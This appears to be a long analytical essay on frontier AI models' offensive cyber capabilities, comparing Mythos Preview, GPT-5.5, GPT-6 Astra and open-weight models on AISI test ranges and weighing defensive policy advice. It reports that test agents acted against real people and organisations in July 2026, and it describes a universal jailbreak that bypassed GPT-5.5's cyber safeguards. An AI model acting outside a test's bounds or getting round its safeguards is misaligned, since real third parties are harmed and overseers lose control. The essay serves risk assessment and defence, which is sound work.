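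The Decoder reported that AISI, like Anthropic, saw these cyber skills as a by-product of general improvements. That would explain why two companies reached the same level at almost the same time. If ordinary work on a better coding model produces most of the skills, a company doesn't need a special hacking programme to catch up.

But that comparison used the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 never completed Cooling Tower. If the newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5 were equally good, a split this uneven across the two ranges would occur about 7% of the time. This suggests that the newer checkpoint is better, but showing a real lead would require evidence from other tests.

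### How Epoch AI combined the tests

Epoch AI couldn't simply average the scores on the fifteen or so benchmarks in its cyber index, because few models had taken all the tests and some tests are much harder than others. The index is a modified version of Epoch AI's general one, which estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark together. The basic formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

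where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%.

This makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 50% on a hard one, and model C scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. With *a* set to 1, C's capability is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore two units harder, and B is two units more capable than A.

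The result depends on how comparable the scores are. Epoch AI took some from companies' own documents and read others off charts. It also estimated the highest achievable score on some tests. ExploitGym contains 898 real software flaws, and its creators thought only 60–70% of them could give an attacker full control over what code runs. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as the maximum, and found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

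Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the trend since early 2025 would have. GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead of the trend. The margins of error on the two leads overlap, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench. Only SCONE-Bench, which tests attacks on programs that handle cryptocurrency, is Anthropic's own, so the lead doesn't depend mainly on Anthropic's own claims. These tests also left room for a better model to score higher, whereas Mythos Preview was already near the maximum on two older benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym.

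This saturation and the mix-up between checkpoints both made Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look more equal than they were.

### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public without a cyber catastrophe. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's extra caution may have been unnecessary, or that a shortage of computing power was the real reason for restricting access.

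The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released the newer checkpoint. That version was probably stronger than GPT-5.5, and the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which bypassed those safeguards on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its protections, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. An attacker would still have needed to find such a jailbreak and avoid being banned.

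The sceptics had a stronger case about finding vulnerabilities. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That weakens the claim that only Mythos Preview could have found them, although recognising a flaw someone else has found may be easier than finding it in a large program.

Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. But those tools had already searched curl, which is one of the world's most heavily audited programs. The result could mean that Mythos Preview was no better than the earlier tools, or that they had left little to find.

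Epoch AI accepted much of this argument. The number of high- and critical-severity flaws found across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The extra spending under Project Glasswing may explain much of this rise, which would make it weaker evidence for the model than it appears. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the project, gave similar credit to OpenAI's models. It said the leading models together had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

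A fairer comparison would give each model the same search budget. The closest test is one of Anthropic's, which requires models to find a flaw and use it, at least by crashing the program. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. The improvement is clear but much smaller than in writing exploits, where earlier models rarely succeeded.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities probably lay mainly in judging their severity and raising fewer false alarms. That could still matter a lot. If most reports are false alarms, skilled people spend their time rejecting them, and a model that can test a suspected vulnerability by building an exploit saves much of that work.

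### How long the lead lasted

Axios reported that Anthropic had expected six to 18 months to pass before another company released a model with similar cyber capabilities. Mythos Preview's first checkpoint led on AISI's tests for about three weeks.

The newer checkpoint stayed ahead for longer. UK AISI and CAISI reported that, by 12 August at the latest, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Those two matched or beat the newer checkpoint's 6 of 10 after about four months. The institutes don't name the models, so some may be Anthropic's own, and its competitors may have taken longer.

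By late October, OpenAI was clearly ahead of Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave these scores on Epoch AI's cyber index:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 171 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 171 |

Mythos Preview scored three points higher than GPT-5.5, a smaller gap than the five points OpenAI had gained between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra then beat Mythos Preview by six points. Mantell and Stewart warn that a gap of a point or two means little because some scores come from only a few tests.

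If progress had returned to the old trend, the best models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November, seven months after its announcement. OpenAI had passed that level by 23 October, and perhaps well before. Anthropic's estimate was therefore too long for the first checkpoint, but six months may have been about right for the version its partners used.

### Open-weight models catch up

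Open-weight models were further behind. In July, AISI compared GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, with older closed models. On the narrow suite, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. From these results, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months.

DeepSeek V4-Pro fits that range less well. It was five months behind on the narrow suite, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that hadn't been the best at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on long attacks. AISI also cautioned that it couldn't use its estimate to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

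Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But it averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. On ExploitBench's 41 flaws, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this weakness may come from distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who collects answers from Claude would get few useful examples of exploits. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since it depends on Moonshot having relied heavily on such answers.

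The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compared it with Mythos Preview's successor from June on three new ranges with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. AISI called Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level and concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi completed all 23 steps of the first range, Doing Life, in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 2. Kimi averaged 20 steps and Mythos 5 averaged 19. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once in 10 attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Neither model completed the third range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts.

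These samples are too small to show that Kimi was better, or to rule out that it was somewhat worse. Two models can also fail the same range by very different amounts, so a shared failure is weak evidence that they are similar. The finding of comparable performance therefore rests mostly on the two Doing Life ranges. AISI didn't test exploit development, Kimi K3's main weakness, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be behind in that area.

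Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, about four and a half months later. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the wait for a downloadable model was somewhere between just under five months and just under six. Other estimates of the gap are similar, except for one that covers general ability:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
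| AISI, internal tests | Cyber, open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research, via The Decoder | Cyber time horizons | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, mainly GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Faisal on AISI's December tests | Cyber ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4.5 months |

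In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the best closed models in general ability. A larger gap in hacking than in other skills would fit the distillation theory, but Raschka's method differs too much from the other methods to settle the question.

Since Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably about as good as Mythos Preview at attacking networks. If so, it took about seven months for a capability that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations to become available to anyone with enough computing power to run Kimi K3.1 Pro.

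### Why the gap matters

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer reliably watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users or fix safeguards that fail. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because people with the weights can often easily undo it.

AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without a jailbreak, and the model refused none of the tasks. Each successful attack on the harder Doing Life range cost about $42, according to Faisal. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model still matched Mythos 5, but without a test from before that change, it's unclear whether the reduction was small or the original was stronger still.

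The gap therefore gives defenders months to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed how an open-weight model could make slow repairs more dangerous. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

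The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the danger was exaggerated. In the autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April. In his view, GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and little had visibly changed in the month after its release. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by this argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but admitted he was nervous about it. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. With the Firefox exploits, for example, the attacker still has to get someone to visit a malicious website.

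GLM-5.3 is a poor test of his claim, however. It scored below GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, and it came out after defenders had spent months using better models to fix flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers a stronger model while many of those flaws were still unfixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a closer match in capability, but its weights have been public only since November, and it also came out after months of fixes. According to Faisal, AISI expects that sometime in 2027 open-weight models will match the best closed models of December 2026.

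## Would it succeed against a well-defended network?

AISI's April conclusion covered only small, weakly defended networks, and nobody has since published a test of Mythos Preview against a well-defended one. The model would probably do much worse on such a network than on The Last Ones, but the evidence for this comes from other models. In November 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which had a much better protected network but no security team to stop them.

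The owners of a hardened network install updates, limit what each account can do and switch off what they don't need, which can leave an intruder with few weaknesses, or none, to exploit. An actively defended network also has staff or software that detect an attack and respond while it is under way, so it can stop an intruder who has found a way through. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defences, and their designers had deliberately left weaknesses in them.

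### Access and planted weaknesses

Starting inside the network makes both ranges easier, but nobody has measured by how much for Mythos Preview. If the newer checkpoint had a 20% chance of getting into a particular company's network, its 60% completion rate on The Last Ones would imply a 12% chance of success overall, assuming the rest of the attack was no harder than the range. The 20% is hypothetical, and the true figure would vary a lot between companies.

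The advantage matters less if the attacker doesn't need the model to break in. Criminals can buy stolen passwords, and a dishonest employee already has access. For this reason, security testers often start from inside a network, an approach they call "assumed compromise". The ranges are therefore fairly realistic tests of what could happen after a common kind of breach, though not of a whole attack by AI.

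The planted weaknesses also make the ranges easier, because they guarantee a way through. The best way to measure this effect would be to test the same model on two versions of one network, with and without the planted route. No one has published such a test. Zero Energy has no planted route, but it also has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect.

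A range may be harder than a real network in one respect. Large organisations accumulate forgotten accounts, old machines and badly configured software, which can leave several unintended routes through the network. A model that gets stuck at one step of the range's designed attack chain may have no way around it, while on a messier network it might find another route.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents can cope with a large, real network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites ARTEMIS, a system of several AI agents that looked for weaknesses on a university network with 8,000 hosts and did better than nine of the ten human testers who took part. But ARTEMIS is a different system from Mythos Preview, and finding weaknesses is different from linking them into a complete attack.

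### What active defenders change

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured the effect of active defences directly in their main experiment. They ran an AI attacker on simulated networks with no defenders, then on the same networks with AI defenders that could fix weaknesses, watch for intrusions and respond to them.

On two of the networks, one with 6 hosts and one with 30, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the most effective defensive arrangement. In a military intelligence scenario, the number of hosts it compromised fell from 16 to zero. Defence helped less on a simulated company network, where the attacker compromised 45% fewer hosts and progressed at about a third of the speed it had reached without a defender.

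The paper summarises these results as a fall in attackers' success from 41–100% to 0–55%. Those ranges mix captured flags with captured hosts, and the first includes networks that never had a defender. The before-and-after results for a single network are more informative.

Part of the improvement came from hardening the machines rather than catching the attacker. On the platform with the 6- and 30-host networks, the defenders spent their first few minutes on this, and each attack lasted only an hour. An attacker with several days might have found another way in. Most of the researchers also work for security companies, which have an interest in showing that active defence works. The experiment still shows that a defender can turn certain success into complete failure on some networks, but it doesn't show how Mythos Preview would do against a human security team.

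The quality of the defender's response also mattered. On the company network, a smaller AI model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, but it failed to replace stolen credentials and locked itself out of the system. The attacker took over 11 of 13 hosts, the same number as with no defence.

Human security teams can also miss attacks. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tested two critical infrastructure organisations using red teams, which attack an organisation with its permission. Both red teams gained deep control of the networks, and only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that important organisations are not always well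 defended.

Even imperfect detection could greatly reduce a long attack's chance of success, because each step gives defenders another chance to notice it. Suppose defenders have the same chance, *d*, of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. The probability that an attacker gets through all 32 steps without being stopped is then (1 − *d*)³². The last column multiplies this by the newer checkpoint's 60% completion rate.

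| Chance that defenders stop the attack at each step | Chance that they never stop it | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 1% | 72% | 43% |
| 2% | 52% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *d* for Mythos Preview. Real detection also varies by action. Copying a large database may set off an alarm while reading a file does not. One alarm may be enough to stop the attack, but only if someone acts on it.

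### Setting off alerts

AISI did not penalise Mythos Preview for actions that would trigger security alerts. This makes the ranges easier than a network where such actions have consequences, but nobody has measured by how much. Because the model had no reason to avoid alerts, a noisy attack on The Last Ones doesn't show how quietly it could attack if it needed to.

The security company Irregular has tested this skill in other models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that OpenAI model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks that each test a single skill:

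| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The newer model was better at attacking but not noticeably better at evasion (avoiding detection), so progress on undefended ranges may overstate progress against monitored networks. However, the scores don't give the probability of going undetected in a real company's network, and Mythos Preview's strengths may differ from those of OpenAI's models.

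### Ways the tests may understate the model

AISI's set-up also held the models back. Raising the 100-million-token limit would probably have helped the first checkpoint more than the newer one, whose progress had levelled off. A better scaffold might have helped both.

The models also worked without human help. A skilled operator could point out a missed clue, stop the model from repeating a failed approach or take over at a step it couldn't manage. This might help most where a model gets stuck at one obstacle, as the first checkpoint did in Cooling Tower. AISI's range results don't show how much an operator would help.

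These biases don't simply cancel out the ones that make the ranges easier. A larger budget helps a model search for a way through, but on a monitored network each extra command could also set off an alarm. A human operator could be more useful there, because an experienced attacker may know which actions draw attention.

### RAND's study of novices

An earlier study by RAND, an American research organisation, bears on how much skill a person needs to help the AI. It tested whether AI chatbots helped people solve capture-the-flag tasks. The participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds, some of them in cybersecurity. They had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, but they generally struggled. RAND found no statistically significant benefit from the AI, and almost nobody solved the harder tasks.

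In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried the same tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model run commands on a computer. They used Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, which were already publicly available. The agents solved every task, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple prompts that contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and mostly stepped in only when a program froze.

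The researchers ran the agents themselves rather than holding a new trial with novices. A real novice might not be able to install the tool or recognise that it had frozen. The models were also newer than those in the first study and could run commands rather than only give advice, and the results don't separate the effects of these two changes. Still, the title's claim seems reasonable for tasks like these, because simple instructions were enough.

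The agents attacked systems that nobody was defending, so the study doesn't show that novices could now break into a well-defended company. It is also about weaker models than Mythos Preview. The study warns more directly about systems without the latest security fixes. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will be able to exploit many of these very soon, if they can't already.

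They also saw one model save time and money by using progress a different model had made earlier on the same system. This can't happen on AISI's ranges if each attempt starts on a fresh copy.

Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, partly because the existing tasks have become too easy. They also point out that AI may help defenders, which attack-only tests don't measure. But tests with defenders cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. A model could score 60% against one security team and 10% against another, which would make it hard to track progress unless every model faced the same team.

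AI defenders could be more consistent. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will also stay difficult for longer, because better models improve both attack and defense. This holds in a laboratory, where the researchers choose both models. In practice, an attacker may have a better model than the company it targets, or the company may not use one.

### Zero Energy

In April, AISI promised tests on hardened and defended networks, including ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual computers, and real-time incident response. It has since built several harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after its test agents, mostly running Mythos 5, acted against real people and organisations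 in July 2026. It resumed most testing around 1 October.

Zero Energy imitates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The aim was to test whether models could find and exploit a route through such a network when nobody had planted one, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

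The range differs from The Last Ones in some of the ways that matter most, but not all of them:

| Feature | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted route | Yes | No |
| Security design | Weakly defended by design | Follows many standard defensive practices |
| Starting point | Inside the network, without passwords | Meant to be outside, but in effect inside, without passwords |
| Automated defences | None | Software that protects individual computers |
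| Security team | None | None |

Zero Energy's network has separate sections for corporate systems, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and internal traffic that is encrypted or digitally signed, which makes it harder to read or forge. AISI told the model to gain administrator control over the Windows systems in the research section and gave it no hints about how to do so.

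AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, but AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

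| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

By the cautious Clopper–Pearson method, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a long-run success rate as low as about 74%. For 11 out of 11, the lower limit is about 72%. The success rates don't show that either model is more reliable, but GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly more efficient. Its median run took a little over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's and cost about 40% as much.

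GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026) used that time in the headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, but the typical run took about three times as long. Thesis9 also criticised coverage that compared the five hours with the five months spent building the range. Building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster the model is than a human attacker.

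GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run, and its median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, at least half would have failed. The model's measured success rate therefore depends on the token limit, which a real attacker can raise for less than $200.

AISI reported that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. This behaviour may matter as much as how often the models succeeded. If a network has no obvious weaknesses, a model that can do its own research has a better chance of finding those the network's designers missed than a model that can only recognise familiar ones.

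AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for longer. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the institute's toughest tests the first time it ran them. AISI called the results a rapid advance since April. That seems right, even though AISI can't quantify how much harder the new range is than The Last Ones.

### How well defended was Zero Energy?

Zero Energy was hardened but not fully defended. According to AISI, it had no security team and no human or AI incident response. The results therefore don't show whether the models could have avoided detection, kept their access after someone noticed them or caused real damage. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, a security team would have had about 15 hours to notice the attack. That is enough time to stop it if the alarms work and someone is watching, but perhaps not if an alert goes unread over a weekend.

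A misconfiguration also made the range easier. AISI had meant the models to start outside the internal network, but they could reach internal systems from the beginning. Although they had no login credentials, this access effectively gave them a foothold. The result is therefore evidence about moving through a hardened network, but it provides little evidence about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

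Zorz lists other ways the range differed from a well-run company's network. AISI had turned off a set of built-in Windows protections because they didn't work well on the range's simulated machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so they were at least ten weeks out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Either gap could have helped the models, but AISI's results don't show whether it did, or by how much.

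The network's small size and lack of cloud services could have made the task easier or harder. Most organisations use cloud services to manage logins and have employees who make mistakes. An attacker on one of their networks would have more to search through, but also more possible ways in. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up recently published weaknesses or download new tools, as a human attacker could.

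As usual in its cyber tests, AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so someone using the public version would have to get around its protections to get the same results. OpenAI said it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and that it vets people who want broader access for security work. These measures restrict who can use the capability, but they don't make a company's network harder for the model to attack.

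Irregular reached a less alarming conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, which AISI also tested. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This may not contradict AISI's result. Zero Energy was arguably not fully hardened, since it had some protections turned off, lacked recent updates and contained an accidental foothold for the models. The two organisations also used different targets, and a model's success can vary between hard targets.

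The difference matters for OpenAI's rating system, whose highest level of cyber risk is "Critical". According to OpenAI, a model reaches that level if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models, mainly because of the second criterion. Irregular's result makes it less clear how far the rating applies to the best-protected targets. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, which fits that model's failure on Zero Energy.

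### What this means for Mythos Preview

The OpenAI models' success doesn't show what Mythos Preview could have done. They came out months later, and by October GPT-6 Astra was clearly ahead of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Mythos Preview may also have different strengths. In April, AISI had no suitable range for testing whether it could solve Zero Energy.

Mythos 5, Mythos Preview's successor, is a closer comparison. Faisal reported that it failed to complete Zero Energy in any of 12 attempts in AISI's December tests. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, so Mythos Preview would probably have failed most or all of the time too. However, 12 failures are compatible with a long-run success rate of up to about 26% for Mythos 5, and the December runs may differ from the November ones if AISI had corrected the misconfiguration by then.

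GPT-5.6 Sol's failure supports the same conclusion. It is a later model than GPT-5.5, which roughly matched the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview on AISI's tests. But this comparison is less direct, because the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was probably stronger than GPT-5.5 and the models come from different companies.

Mythos 5 completed another of AISI's new ranges, Doing Life, in 2 of 10 attempts. That range also has stronger security than The Last Ones, so better security doesn't necessarily stop Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's chances probably fall gradually as networks get harder, from 60% on The Last Ones to near zero on Zero Energy. None of these tests included a security team, and one that responded in time would lower the chances further.

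## Is strengthening the basics the right response?

Strengthening the basics is the right first step for most organisations, though insurance data and the attacks of autumn 2026 support this advice more directly than AISI's tests of Mythos Preview do. The tests showed that an AI attacker could take over a weakly secured network, but not that AISI's recommended measures would have stopped it. By December, however, the best models could break into a network that followed many standard practices, and the NCSC was asking organisations to make repairs much faster and keep fewer systems on the open internet.

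### What officials advised in April

AISI recommended regular security updates, robust access controls, secure configuration and comprehensive logging. It thought other models with similar skills were likely to follow, so the advice would matter even if Mythos Preview stayed restricted.

The measures work at different points in a long intrusion. Suppose an intruder controls a receptionist's laptop and wants the payroll database. Security updates repair known flaws in the machines along the way, but they don't help if the intruder finds an administrator's password or a flaw nobody knew about. Access controls limit what a stolen password can open, and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone, can stop an intruder who has only the password. Secure configuration includes switching off unused services and separating parts of the network,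 so the laptop may have no connection to the payroll server.

Logging records who logged in where and what they copied. It doesn't block an intruder, but it gives staff a chance to spot one partway through an attack. If they miss the intruder, the logs help them work out afterwards which machines to clean and which passwords to replace.

AISI also pointed organisations to Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme run by the NCSC. It requires five kinds of protection: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, control of user accounts and protection against malicious software. Organisations must install fixes for critical and high-risk flaws within 14 days. For the basic certificate, an assessor reviews an organisation's answers to a questionnaire. Cyber Essentials Plus adds technical tests of the organisation's systems.

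The scheme doesn't require one of AISI's four measures, comprehensive logging, so a certified company may have no record of what an intruder did.

Two days after AISI published its results, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, sent business leaders an open letter. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, wrote that the steps against AI-driven attacks were the same as those against traditional ones. They made three requests:

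- Discuss cyber risk regularly at board level, and rehearse the response to a serious incident.
- Get Cyber Essentials and build its requirements into supply chains. Large organisations should also use the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding NCSC standard that covers detection and recovery.
- Follow NCSC advice and join Early Warning, its free service that tells organisations about possible attacks on them.

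Kendall and Jarvis also wrote that AISI had assessed the capabilities of the best models to be doubling every four months. AISI's published estimate was 4.7 months, and it covered only cyber tasks. Unless the ministers had a newer figure, they overstated the pace. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, compared with 5.9-fold at AISI's published rate, though the advice would be the same in either case.

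Officials also wanted defenders to use AI. A joint post by AISI and the NCSC described how organisations could prepare now to help defenders keep an advantage as AI improves. According to the UK government, a week after the open letter Jarvis asked AI companies to help build systems that could find and fix flaws in critical networks on their own. He called this a "generational endeavour", so he probably didn't expect such systems to be protecting networks soon.

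The NCSC has also issued guidance on vulnerabilities found with the most advanced AI models, as described in Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. The guidance warns that these models can help both attackers and defenders find weaknesses, and tells defenders to manage the risk with stronger security controls. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. A company that finds 500 flaws with AI but can fix only 20 a week needs 25 weeks to fix them all, and an attacker with a similar model might find some of the same flaws in the meantime. A company that already struggles to install ordinary updates would gain little from finding more flaws.

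### Do the test results support the advice?

AISI argued that basic security measures are important because Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security. This conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the tests alone, because a model that can exploit weakly defended systems may also be able to exploit well-defended ones.

AISI could have tested the advice by running the model on The Last Ones as built and on a copy with the recommended measures in place. If the newer checkpoint had completed the copy in none of ten attempts, compared with six of ten on the original, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.01. That would be good evidence that the measures worked, at least on that network. Testing the measures one at a time would be even more useful, because a small company with little money needs to know whether to start with updates or passwords. AISI has not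 published either comparison.

The Last Ones had no staff to read logs, so even perfect logging would have made no difference there, and measuring the value of logging would need a different test.

AISI's April post doesn't specify which of the 32 steps depended on missing updates, weak passwords or poor configuration, so it is also unclear how many the basics would have blocked. If most steps depended on such flaws, an ordinary well-run company would be much harder to attack than the range, but the basics would help less if the range's designers mainly used subtler weaknesses.

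The experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues comes closest to the missing comparison, but their AI defenders both hardened the machines and responded to intrusions, so the result doesn't show what the basics would achieve alone.

The best figure for the effect of Cyber Essentials comes from insurers. Horne (2024), the NCSC's chief executive, cited research finding that organisations with the scheme's controls were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. If 50 in every 1,000 organisations without the controls made a claim, 4 in every 1,000 with them would.

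This is a correlation, and organisations that adopt the controls may be more careful in other ways, such as training their staff better. Only a very large difference of that kind could explain the whole gap, so the controls probably help a lot. The figure also predates attacks run largely by AI. Some of the benefit in 2024 may have come from criminals giving up on well-secured companies and choosing easier ones. When an attack costs a few hundred dollars or less and needs little human effort, attackers have less reason to be selective.

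### The attacks of autumn 2026

By November, the NCSC had evidence from real attacks. Its paper *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks". These scaffolds were originally built for authorised security tests, and they let a model carry out much of an attack itself.

The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combined the frameworks with cheap open models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. Their attacks were faster and more thorough than those of people without such tools, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC concluded that best practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

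This is better evidence for the advice than AISI's ranges provide, because the attackers and victims were real. But the NCSC can only judge attacks it has learned about, and those are less likely to include quiet attacks through unknown flaws. "Nearly everything" is also a judgement rather than a measured rate, and "best practice" covers more than the five controls in Cyber Essentials.

The finding also reflects what attackers were using that autumn. Most criminals had access only to models weaker than the best closed ones, so the range of attacks that best practice can stop may change as stronger open-weight models spread.

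### Can organisations install updates fast enough?

An update protects only the organisations that have installed it, and its release can show attackers where the flaw was. In May 2025 the NCSC said that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Lee's Firefox experiment, in which an open-weight model built exploits from public fixes before those fixes had reached users, suggests that the NCSC was right.

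Faster exploit development changes the situation most for organisations that install fixes quickly. Suppose attackers need five days to turn a published fix into an exploit. A company that installs the fix after three days is safe, while one that uses the full 14 days allowed by Cyber Essentials is exposed for nine. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the slower company's exposure rises from nine days to 13, which is not much worse, and the faster company's rises from zero to two.

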